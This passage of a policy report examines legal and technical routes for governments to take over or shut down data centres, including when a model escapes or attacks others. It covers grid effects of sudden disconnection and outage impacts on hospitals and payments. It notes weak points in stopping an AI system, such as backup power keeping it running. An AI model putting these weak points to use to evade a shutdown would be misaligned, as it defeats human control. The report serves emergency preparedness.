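The administrator was appointed in a separate court case. Individual board members had asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist commercial court in Amsterdam, to examine how the company was run. The court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, gave a temporary director the decisive vote and moved all but one of the shares to a trustee. The government insists it had no part in those measures. The measures give the court's appointees control of the company without making the state its owner, and they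 have lasted much longer than the minister's order.

Karremans's order was meant to protect Europe's supply of chips, and it left production in Europe free to continue. But China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which interrupted that supply. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, citing constructive talks with China.

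The company remained divided after Zhang's suspension. Nexperia's Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted its shipments of wafers, the silicon discs that factories make into chips. Headquarters replied that the Chinese unit had ignored its instructions. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) reports that Zhang remained suspended and the voting rights stayed under independent administration.

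In November 2026 a Dutch court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. It also ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from a Chinese court, with penalties of up to €300 million for disobedience. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Nexperia has also begun a Dutch case for damages, and Wingtech and its holding company valued their own claim in Guangdong at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).

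The Dutch authorities gained legal control of the headquarters, but they could not make a factory in China follow its instructions. This problem may be even worse with cloud companies, because engineers in one country can operate machines in another. A foreign parent company that opposed a takeover might be able to lock the new managers out within minutes.

### What a US president could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the main American law for directing private industry for national defence, contains no general power to seize a working facility. Its compulsory powers concern what a company supplies and to whom. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three current parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them first. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand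 production, and Title VII contains definitions and other powers.

Title I could still affect a data centre. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes three powers. The first, which officials use regularly, moves government orders to the front of the queue. The other two are broader: one compels a company to accept a contract, and the other lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. If a war destroyed part of a region's computing capacity, officials could use a priority order to make a cloud provider run military work first on the remaining machines, but the provider would keep operating them.

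It is much less clear whether the president could use the allocation power to stop a model. In theory, an order reserving every accelerator at a site for government work would displace the dangerous job. But presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War, and Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from ambiguous wording. The company would also have to carry out the order itself, so the power would be of little use against an operator that had already refused an order.

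The Act was nearly tested on AI in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give the military unrestricted access to its model by that Friday. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Act to make it adapt the model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's contract prohibited using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

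The strength of the government's case depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue it was asking for the same product on different terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. An order to retrain the model would look more like a demand for a new product, and the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a company's choices about how its model behaves.

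Lawfare reports that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation, giving the military six months to move away from Anthropic's services. No court ruled on the Act. The dispute shows why officials might prefer compulsion to a takeover. Taking over a data centre would not have given the Pentagon a retrained model, because the retraining required Anthropic's engineers.

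Even these powers may lapse, because Congress extended the Act only until 11 December 2026. The extension was part of a stopgap budget described in ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* confirms that the budget became law. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for five years but let the president use Title I priorities only after a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency has been declared. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

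Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of facilities in wartime, but it fits a cable station better than a data centre. A president who seized a data centre without statutory authority would have to claim the power directly from the Constitution, and the owner would almost certainly ask a court to block the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. If a site has several owners, the government might owe money to more than one.

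### Seizing a leased data centre

At a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in England, a British landlord owns the building, generators and cooling. An American cloud provider rents the halls, and its engineers in the United States control the software that manages the machines. An investment fund owns the 50,000 accelerators and leases them to the cloud provider. A model developer rents 6,400 of them, enough for 100 copies of the large model from the earlier example, and a hospital group uses some of the rest. Officials think the developer's model is attacking other companies, but the developer and the cloud provider believe the alarm is false.

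Suppose Parliament has passed a data centre law modelled on the steel Act, and ministers use it to take control of the landlord's company. They then control the building's doors, power, cooling and cable entry points. They can shut down a whole room, but they cannot see which racks are running the model, because that information is in the cloud provider's scheduler. If they cut power to the wrong room, they may disconnect the hospitals and leave the attack running.

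| Party that the state takes over | What the state would hold | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power, cooling and cable entries | Knowledge of whose job is on which machine |
| Fund that owns the chips | Legal title to the accelerators | Passwords, and the right to use the chips while the lease lasts |
| Cloud provider's British subsidiary | Local contracts, records and staff | Control software and senior engineers in the United States |
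| Model developer | Rights to the model, and its weights if it can decrypt them | Copies that others hold, and staff willing to help |

Taking over the fund would achieve almost nothing, because the fund never had the passwords to its own chips and so could not pass them to the state. Officials could erase the servers and install their own software, but this would destroy evidence and probably the hospitals' data, and it might take weeks.

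The cloud provider's subsidiary is a better target because its staff may know how the site works. However, the American parent could cancel their access as soon as it heard of the takeover. The steel Act lets officials demand help from anyone who deals with the equipment, but a similar clause would be much easier to enforce against an engineer in London than one in Seattle.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, told Kelly that Britain was giving foreign powers and technology companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. In a survey that Kelly cites, 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to cloud services. Civo and other British providers would gain business if the government bought from them, but Boost's argument applies directly to the example, since officials could hold every machine at the site and still depend on an American company to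 run it.

If the developer has encrypted the model weights and keeps the keys elsewhere, officials who take over the facility and restart the machines will not be able to read the weights. This does not matter if they want the model to stop, but it could defeat the purpose of the takeover if they want to keep the model running for a public service that depends on it.

Taking control of the building is more useful for stopping machines than for operating them. But a willing landlord can stop the machines when the state directs it to, so a takeover helps only if the landlord refuses or has abandoned the site. Even then, the state needs the cloud provider's records to avoid shutting down every tenant.

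A government that wanted to run such a site would have to prepare beforehand. It could require the cloud provider to keep a sealed set of administrator credentials in the country and enough local staff to use them. It could also require regular tests of whether those staff can run the site with the foreign connection cut. The credentials would need strong protection, because anyone who stole them could control thousands of machines.

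### Does ownership add anything?

In an emergency that lasts days or weeks, ownership adds little to a strong power of direction. The steel Act lets ministers enter the premises, replace managers and make contracts without taking ownership. At the leased site, the state would face the same locked machines and missing passwords whether it took ownership or temporary control. The government's June order against Anthropic also worked without a change of ownership.

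Cost is another reason to prefer temporary control in a short emergency. Suppose that renting one accelerator costs $2 an hour, including its share of the building and electricity, and that buying one costs $30,000. For the site's 50,000 accelerators,

*rent = 50,000 × $2 × 24 = $2.4 million a day*

*purchase = 50,000 × $30,000 = $1.5 billion*

At invented prices, requisitioning a facility for 30 days would cost $72 million, and rent would take 625 days to equal the price of the chips alone. A state that bought the chips could resell them, but it would bear the loss in value as newer models came out.

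Ownership becomes more useful when an emergency goes on so long that nobody is willing to keep running the site under government orders. A private owner has little reason to replace old equipment or sign long contracts if a minister can overrule it at any time. A state that owns the site can do both, and it can also close part of the site or sell it to a company it trusts. Nationalisation also lets the state remove an owner that keeps obstructing its orders. These reasons support nationalising a failing operator of national importance more than they support nationalising a site in response to an escaped AI agent.

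### The case for a takeover power, and its risks

The best argument for a takeover power is that it could keep a data centre running when its operator becomes insolvent. Ordinary insolvency law may keep a viable business open while creditors look for a buyer, but creditors cannot be relied on to fund a site that loses money every day. A power to direct the operator and pay its staff for a few months would give hospitals and banks time to move their systems. This use has the closest precedent of those discussed here, because the British government did essentially the same thing at Scunthorpe.

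Temporary control could also help when an operator is able to stop a dangerous computing job safely but refuses. Without the power to put someone else in charge, officials might have to either let the job run or cut electricity to the whole facility. New managers could stop only the machines running the job, provided they had the necessary access and knowledge.

That condition is hard to meet, because expertise can leave with the staff. The few engineers who understand a large AI cluster could easily find other jobs, and ordering reluctant employees to cooperate would not make them work quickly or carefully. A steelworks also needs skilled staff, but a data centre may depend on a server in another country to check its operators' credentials as well. A takeover against the company's wishes might therefore make an accident more likely in the first days, when officials most need the site to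 run normally.

Investors may also avoid a country where ministers can take over a data centre under a broad public interest test. This risk is hard to measure, and companies have reason to exaggerate it when they oppose a law. But the steel Act would worry most investors, because an owner could have to pay for the government's intervention, with no right to compensation. A data centre law could reduce the risk by guaranteeing compensation, limiting control to a fixed period and excluding owners' other sites. Governments should also expect foreign owners' home countries to retaliate, as China did over Nexperia.

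The objection that a takeover concentrates state power is more serious for AI than for steel. Officials who controlled a large data centre might be able to read tenants' records, put their own work first or run a model without its safeguards. In the February dispute, the Pentagon already threatened to use compulsion to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar James Baker's point that a possible power can give officials enough leverage to get what they want without using it.

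Such powers can also spread beyond their original purpose. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. The Trump administration recently said it would use the Act to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, though experts told CBS News that this would do little to lower fuel prices (*Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). A subsidy is much less intrusive than a takeover, but this history is a reason to define a data centre emergency narrowly.

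A takeover law could let ministers act at once but require a judge to approve control lasting more than a few days. It could forbid officials from copying tenants' data or model weights except as evidence, and require them to record every command they give the machines. An outside inspector would also need the power to order the state to stop, because the government would otherwise be judging the safety of its own operation.

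## What sudden disconnection and return do to the power grid

However officials stop a large data centre, the grid loses a lot of demand, perhaps within seconds. Nobody has yet ordered several sites to stop at once. But on 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia took about 3,800 megawatts of demand off the grid without warning after one power line failed, and the grid coped. That event and a smaller one in 2024 are the best evidence of what such an order might do, although both were accidents and the computers kept running on backup power.

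### Why losing a customer raises frequency and voltage

When a large customer suddenly disconnects, power stations briefly keep producing as much as before. The surplus energy speeds up their spinning turbines and generators. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America, so the frequency rises, whereas in a power shortage it falls.

Heavy machines speed up slowly. The energy stored in their rotation grows with the square of their speed, so making them spin 1 per cent faster takes about 2 per cent more energy. The frequency therefore starts to rise at a rate of

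*f₀ × ΔP / (2E)*

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose a medium-sized grid stores 150 gigawatt-seconds and loses 3.1 gigawatts of data centres:

*60 × 3.1 / (2 × 150) = 0.62 hertz per second*

If nothing reacted, the frequency would take about two seconds to pass 61.2 hertz, the highest frequency at which new data centres in Texas must be able to run indefinitely. In practice, automatic controls at power stations start to reduce output within seconds, so the formula gives only how fast the frequency rises at first.

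Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a much larger grid that covers most of eastern North America. If we assume for illustration that that grid's machines store ten times as much energy, the same loss would at first raise the frequency by only 0.06 hertz per second.

A high frequency is dangerous partly because some power stations may already be at their minimum output and unable to reduce it further. Others disconnect to avoid damage if the frequency rises too far, and if too many did so, the surplus of power would become a shortage.

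Voltage rises for a different reason. Current flowing through lines and transformers lowers the voltage, so operators raise it again with equipment such as capacitor banks. When a large load disconnects, less current flows but the capacitors stay connected, so the voltage climbs. The effect is strongest near the disconnected load, and a large grid gives less protection against it.

### July 2024: six dips in 82 seconds

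NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, causing a permanent fault. Because many faults are brief, power lines often have controls that switch them back on automatically. This line's controls made three attempts at each end, but the fault remained. Nearby customers experienced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

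The utility's protective equipment cleared each fault properly and did not disconnect any data centres. The grid still lost about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load because the sites' own equipment switched it to backup power. How long each site stayed off the grid depended on its design.

| Equipment at the site | Response to a voltage dip | Return to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries, in central units or in each rack | Batteries take over at once | Automatic, soon after the voltage recovers |
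| Flywheel linked to a diesel engine | The flywheel supplies power while the engine starts | Usually by hand |
| Dip counter, added to a battery system | Typically moves the site to backup after three dips in a minute | By hand |

The counters caused most of the lasting loss. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Counting dips is reasonable for one building, since three in a minute suggest an unreliable supply. But these counters were not designed around the line's repeated attempts to switch back on. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the utility and the data centres each had sensible protection, but nobody had coordinated the two.

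The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC judged that neither rise threatened the grid, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

### July 2026: one departure causes another

The larger event began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused sites drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM published these preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy, after a meeting in August.

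Demand across PJM's territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, almost 4 per cent. Early reports put the loss at just over 3 gigawatts, but by November PJM put it at nearly 3.9 gigawatts. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, possibly because some sites had returned to the grid before others left.

PJM told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. It also used other equipment to lower the voltage. PJM reported large swings in frequency and voltage but gave no peak values, and it did not explain how the data centres returned to grid power.

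Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the utility had cleared the fault normally and the sites were "disconnecting too early". Savalia explains that their owners chose such sensitive settings because switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while an interrupted rack of servers can be very expensive. Companies then copied their designs from one campus to the next, so thousands of devices now react to a voltage dip in the same way.

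Dominion's territory had another loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load in February 2025. PJM (2026) reports that its head of system operations, David Souder, called this way of operating "unsustainable" at a September meeting. In Texas, ERCOT has also identified many events since October 2022 in which large computing sites dropped off the grid during an ordinary voltage disturbance.

### Why the return can cause a second disturbance

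By the time a large load returns, operators have usually turned down power stations to match the lower demand. If the load comes back all at once, the grid is short of power. On the medium-sized grid in the earlier example, the instant return of 3.1 gigawatts would start the frequency falling at 0.62 hertz per second. The voltage would also drop as current increased. If it dropped far enough, sensitive sites might switch to batteries again and restart the cycle.

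The 2024 event did not cause significant trouble of this kind. But NERC warned that a future one could, and recommended that operators' agreements with large customers include ramp rates, which limit how fast the customers' demand may change.

Switching back to the grid by hand gives staff time to check that the supply is stable and to call the utility. But staff at 20 sites might all switch back at once when they hear that the fault is over. A ramp rate, which limits how fast demand returns, spreads out the increase. For example, if power stations can raise their output by 200 megawatts a minute, 3,800 megawatts of demand should take at least 19 minutes to come back.

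How quickly a data centre should return depends on how long it was disconnected. After a voltage dip of a tenth of a second, power stations are still producing enough for everyone, so the data centre should resume its full demand at once. After an hour, they are no longer producing enough to meet that demand, so it should return gradually. Ride-through rules require sites to stay connected during a brief dip or return immediately afterwards, while ramp-rate rules are more useful after a long absence.

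### The Texas ride-through rule

Texas has a binding ride-through rule for large computing sites. State regulators approved it on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), a site must remain connected for at least the following times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
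| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Sites must also be able to run indefinitely between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for 299 seconds at somewhat higher or lower frequencies. Once the voltage recovers from a dip, a site generally has two seconds to return to at least 90 per cent of its previous demand, or half a second if it switched to another power source during a deep dip.

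These limits would have covered the 2024 event, whose longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds, well under the shortest time in the table. The rule also bans dip counters that move a site to backup when it could have ridden through each dip. If a site's equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, the same number that Virginia had in 82 seconds.

The rule's main weakness is that it exempts sites that were running or approved to switch on by 14 November 2025, and many whose owners had signed connection agreements by then. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later makes certain major changes. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) says operators may also ask exempt sites to reduce demand at times to protect the grid. Even so, much of the equipment that caused the problem can stay unchanged. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, wanted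 to exempt more sites by moving the cut-off date to 2027, and later proposed June 2026.

Companies also objected to the cost. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, one industry representative said her members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100-megawatt site. This is an opponent's estimate, but Savalia, who supports coordinated standards, also thinks some existing equipment cannot meet them.

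The rule gives ERCOT unusually direct power over data centres. If a covered site fails to ride through a disturbance and ERCOT decides that its continued operation poses an imminent risk to the grid, ERCOT can make it disconnect. The site must then stay off the grid until its owner shows that it can comply. ERCOT can use this power even when electricity is plentiful, but only in response to the site's electrical behaviour, so it could not disconnect a site for running a dangerous AI system. Industrial customers dispute ERCOT's authority to regulate them at all, and E&E News reported in July that they might sue.

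The Texas rule does not limit how fast a site may reconnect to the grid after spending hours on backup power, so it would do more to prevent a repeat of the 2024 disconnection than to manage the return from one.

### The federal and PJM proposals

PJM had no equivalent rule in force in early December 2026. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) raised concerns that PJM's terms of service lacked ride-through and ramp-rate requirements for large customers. On 16 November, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through rules, effective 16 January 2027, for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. Existing sites would have a year to comply, so the proposal is stricter on them than the Texas rule. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. It has not yet developed the ramp-rate requirements.

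In July, FERC also ordered NERC to file mandatory national standards for computing sites by 31 December 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. The draft covers sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

NERC's draft reliability standards for data centres and crypto loads passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). However, PJM had said in August that the first set of national standards would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which it expected in 2027.

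For now, NERC relies on an alert that it sent to grid companies on 4 May. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions". Companies had to report on their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for failing to take the actions.

Under the alert, grid planners should find out how fast each site's demand can rise and fall, when the site switches to backup power and when it reconnects, and whether it trains models, serves them or does other work. Grid operators should also set up direct communication with computing sites so that they can issue instructions in an emergency. An official planning an AI shutdown would need the same information and contacts, but few of the registers described earlier would provide them.

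### Rapid swings without a fault

Quick swings in a large training run's demand can also disturb the grid, even when the site is working normally. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) cites "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" as one reason for the May alert. These oscillations leave operators little or no time to respond.

Repeated swings in demand make generators work harder and then ease off. In principle, if the swings match the rate at which a generator's shaft naturally twists back and forth, the twisting can grow and wear out the metal. PJM warns more generally that spikes in frequency and voltage can damage grid equipment. Such damage is plausible, but neither NERC's review of the 2024 event nor PJM's account of July 2026 reports any, and both concern sudden disconnections rather than the swings of a training run.

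An emergency order could also cause a large swing in demand. If an operator pauses a training run that fills a campus, most of the site's demand can disappear in seconds even though the site stays connected to the grid. A 1-gigawatt campus that cut its power as fast as the cluster in the London throttling trial would shed about 300 megawatts in 40 seconds. A cut that fast helps in a sudden shortage but is a disadvantage when the grid already has enough power. Power stations could more easily follow the 15-minute ramps in the Phoenix trial.

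### Stopping several sites by order

Risk to the grid is a poor reason to hesitate over stopping one ordinary data centre. Losing 100 megawatts of demand would at first raise the frequency of even the medium-sized grid in the example by only 0.02 hertz per second. The danger comes from stopping several very large sites at once, especially if they are close together or on a small grid.

The Eastern Interconnection absorbed a loss of about 3.8 gigawatts in July. PJM serves around 10 gigawatts of large computing sites, so an order that stopped all of them at once could remove more than two and a half times as much, and the grid might not cope as well. PJM also expects to add up to 30 gigawatts of these sites by 2030, so the same order would become riskier every year.

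Officials might also lose more load than they ordered off. In July, the voltage rise after the first loads disconnected led to a second wave of disconnections 37 per cent as large. If an order stopped three campuses, a fourth nearby might switch to its own generators in response. Grid operators could not easily predict this. NERC examined about 33 gigawatts of operating data centre load and found that grid models could not forecast how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

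The July event may overstate the danger, however, because nobody expected it. An official planning to stop several sites could call the grid operator first, and even 15 minutes' notice would let power stations start reducing their output. The sites could then stop one after another. There would also be no line fault to disturb the voltage at the same moment, unless the emergency included an attack on the grid. But the July event began on a summer weekday morning, when PJM's demand was almost 100 gigawatts. On a mild night, fewer generators would be running and more of them might already be near their minimum output, so losing the same load could have a greater effect.

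When a data centre disconnects, the grid loses the same demand whether the servers keep running, as they did at the Virginia sites, or shut down. Servers that never stopped can put their full load back on the grid within seconds. After a real shutdown, staff would have to restart the machines, so demand would probably rise more slowly. The Virginia events also provide no evidence about how a shutdown would affect hospitals or banks, because the backup power was there to keep their software running.

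The worst choice would be to cut only the grid supply to several sites with full backup, because this would cause the whole disturbance to the grid while leaving the AI system running. If every minute mattered, officials could have the sites isolated first and then have the site operators reduce power in stages agreed with the grid operator.

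## What a shutdown does to hospitals, payments and other services

Backup power kept the computers running during the Virginia disturbances, so evidence about lost services must come from outages that stopped the machines or the software controlling them. In one such outage, a fire at South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 96 systems in September 2025, and the authorities shut down 551 working systems as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025).

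The table compares the fire with three other outages. The London figures come from the review by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the National Health Service trust that runs the hospitals. The Virginia figures come from the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) by Amazon Web Services (AWS).

| Outage | Cause | What stopped | Time until the original fault ended | Time to recover |
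|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals, London, 19 July 2022 | Cooling failed in a heatwave | 371 IT systems | About 6 hours | Several weeks, longer for some systems |
| Daejeon, 26 September 2025 | Battery fire during maintenance | 709 government systems | About 22 hours | 95 days |
| AWS, northern Virginia, 19–20 October 2025 | Software deleted a database's network addresses | The database, the launch of new servers, and services that needed either | Under 3 hours | About 14.5 hours, longer for some systems |
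| AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, 1 March 2026 | Drone strikes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Gulf strikes are the hardest to assess because the American Security Project's account doesn't list the services lost or give a recovery time. According to the account, Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to investigate whether the United States ran military and intelligence work at the sites. If the United States did, AWS's civilian customers there were in danger because they shared the buildings with that work.

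### How one failure reaches many services

The Daejeon systems had little in common except their location. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* lists disruption to post office deliveries, mobile identity cards, the main government web portal and the site for reserving cremations. Companies lost access to the public procurement system. The same government agency had an earlier warning in November 2023, when faulty network equipment disrupted 189 systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings*.

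Cloud customers whose software runs in different buildings can still depend on the same supplier. A cloud company groups the data centres in one area into a region and sells computing from the whole region. The AWS region in northern Virginia is the world's largest, and its October outage affected thousands of websites and apps, including Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The messaging service Signal was down for hours (heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025)). Amazon's call-centre product also failed, so some callers heard a busy tone or silence. A bank that used it could have lost its telephone lines even if its own software ran elsewhere.

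Programs also need to find one another and prove they have permission to connect. The Virginia fault removed from the Domain Name System the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Some customers in other regions could not sign in to manage their machines, because their logins depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users of an AWS data analysis service in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because a defect sent part of the login check to Virginia.

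Customers also depend on their suppliers' systems, which they may not control. In August 2022, while the London hospitals were still recovering, a ransomware attack hit Advanced, a software supplier to the health service. The trust lost two patient record systems until early December, even though the hospitals' own computers were not the target.

Maintenance companies can matter as much as software suppliers. The Daejeon centre was moving its batteries to the basement because a 2022 fire at another data centre had shown that keeping them near servers was dangerous. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), a report on the findings of South Korea's state auditor, describes how a contractor handed its share of the work to another company, which brought in two firms not registered to do it. Those firms dismantled battery racks without fully cutting the power, and sparks probably started the fire. The centre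 had also refused a fire safety inspection, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

The UK government says that 28 per cent of businesses in Britain, and 62 per cent of large ones, rely on data centre services. Ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity. An order against one of them could therefore affect many customers, though the figures do not measure how many have a working alternative.

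### Two sites, one point of failure

A second data centre protects a service only from failures that do not affect both sites. Suppose each site is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both would be down together

*0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001*,

or 0.01 per cent of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose both need the same sign-in service, which is down 0.1 per cent of the time. That adds almost nine hours a year, about ten times as much downtime as the two buildings cause by failing together. A third building would barely help.

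AWS had taken this problem seriously. One program in Virginia regularly drew up plans for directing traffic to DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program, in separate groups of data centres, put those plans into effect. Any copy could do the job alone. But they all changed the same set of address records, and that was where the outage began:

1. One copy became unusually slow while applying an old plan.
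2. A second copy applied a newer plan and started deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only before it started.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and every address for the database disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to fix the records by hand. An earlier DynamoDB failure in the same part of the United States also spread to other AWS services, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*.

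Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. A backup in another region was more useful than extra machines in Virginia, as long as the customer's software and logins could also work without Virginia.

The two London data centres were meant to back each other up, but they stood less than two miles apart and overheated on the same afternoon. Greater distance would have reduced that risk. South Korea now plans to run its 76 most important government systems at two data centres each, so that they can recover within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. However, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo quotes the official in charge as warning that two sites cannot stay synchronised in real time if they are too far apart.

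Only 28 of the 647 Daejeon systems in the first official count had a standby server elsewhere, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

The tools for managing an outage can fail too, as they did when Facebook cut off its own data centres in 2021. The temperature monitoring for St Thomas' ran on the storage equipment it was meant to help protect, and staff lost contact with the monitoring almost an hour before the equipment began to break down. Important recovery instructions were also on that equipment. In Daejeon, officials thought they had lost 647 systems. Thirteen days after the fire, they restored the software that managed the centre and found that the number was 709 (The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*).

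### What the London hospitals lost

Clinicians could not open patients' electronic records, so they took notes on paper and ordered tests and medicines by hand. Local family doctors could not see test results. During the two worst weeks, the trust received 64 per cent of the referrals it would expect in July and carried out 68 per cent of the diagnostic tests. Planned admissions for surgery dropped to 71 per cent of normal and outpatient appointments to 84 per cent. Some services had to pause entirely because they could not work on paper.

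By January 2023 the trust had found no deaths or severe harm caused by the outage, though its investigation was still open. One patient missed a transplant when donor organs became available, but had a successful one later. The trust also found 20 cases of low harm, all short delays or minor errors with medicines.

A hospital can keep most patients safe for weeks without its main computers, at least if other hospitals can help. Several hospitals in south-east London took patients who needed heart or blood vessel surgery, transplants and other specialist care. If a government closed a cloud region that all those hospitals used, diverting patients would help much less, because staff at every hospital would be working on paper at the same time.

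### Public services and payments

South Korea's disease control agency lost its online reporting system for about a month after the fire. It tracked outbreaks with a telephone hotline and commercial online forms. The forms still worked because the companies providing them had their computers elsewhere.

The Daejeon fire destroyed work documents that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies had saved on a shared drive. The drive was too large and slow for the centre to back up elsewhere, so the files were permanently lost, although the service was later restored.

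The centre estimated its direct losses and clean-up costs at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion won if it counted the cost of replacing everything. A study for the state auditor estimated the total damage at about 351 billion won (about $250 million at 1,400 won to the dollar). Much of the difference probably came from lost services. An official deciding whether to close a similar site should therefore focus the cost estimate on the interruption to services, even if the order would leave every machine intact.

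There is less evidence about payments. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025) reports that Korea Post's banking arm went down after the fire on Friday evening and was working again by Monday morning. A weekend without one bank is an inconvenience for most people, who can use cash or another account. Closing a data-centre region shared by several banks and card processors would be more serious, because a card payment usually needs responses from the shop's payment company, the card network and the customer's bank within seconds. Online shops also have no paper backup for card payments like the one hospitals have for prescriptions.

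### Why recovery can fail after the repair

A service can stay down even though engineers have fixed the fault that stopped it. Suppose it can answer 100 requests a second, normally receives 80, and fails for 30 seconds. Each customer's software waits two seconds for an answer and then tries again, up to three times. Every new request can now produce four attempts, so the service faces up to

*80 × (1 + 3) = 320 attempts a second*.

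By the time the service returns, as many as 9,600 attempts may be waiting. The service would need 96 seconds to work through them, but the software that sent them stopped waiting after two. If the service handles attempts in the order they arrived, it spends all its time on answers that nobody will receive. The customers' software keeps retrying, and the queue grows by 220 attempts a second. Computer scientists call this a metastable failure, in which the overload sustains itself after the original fault has gone.

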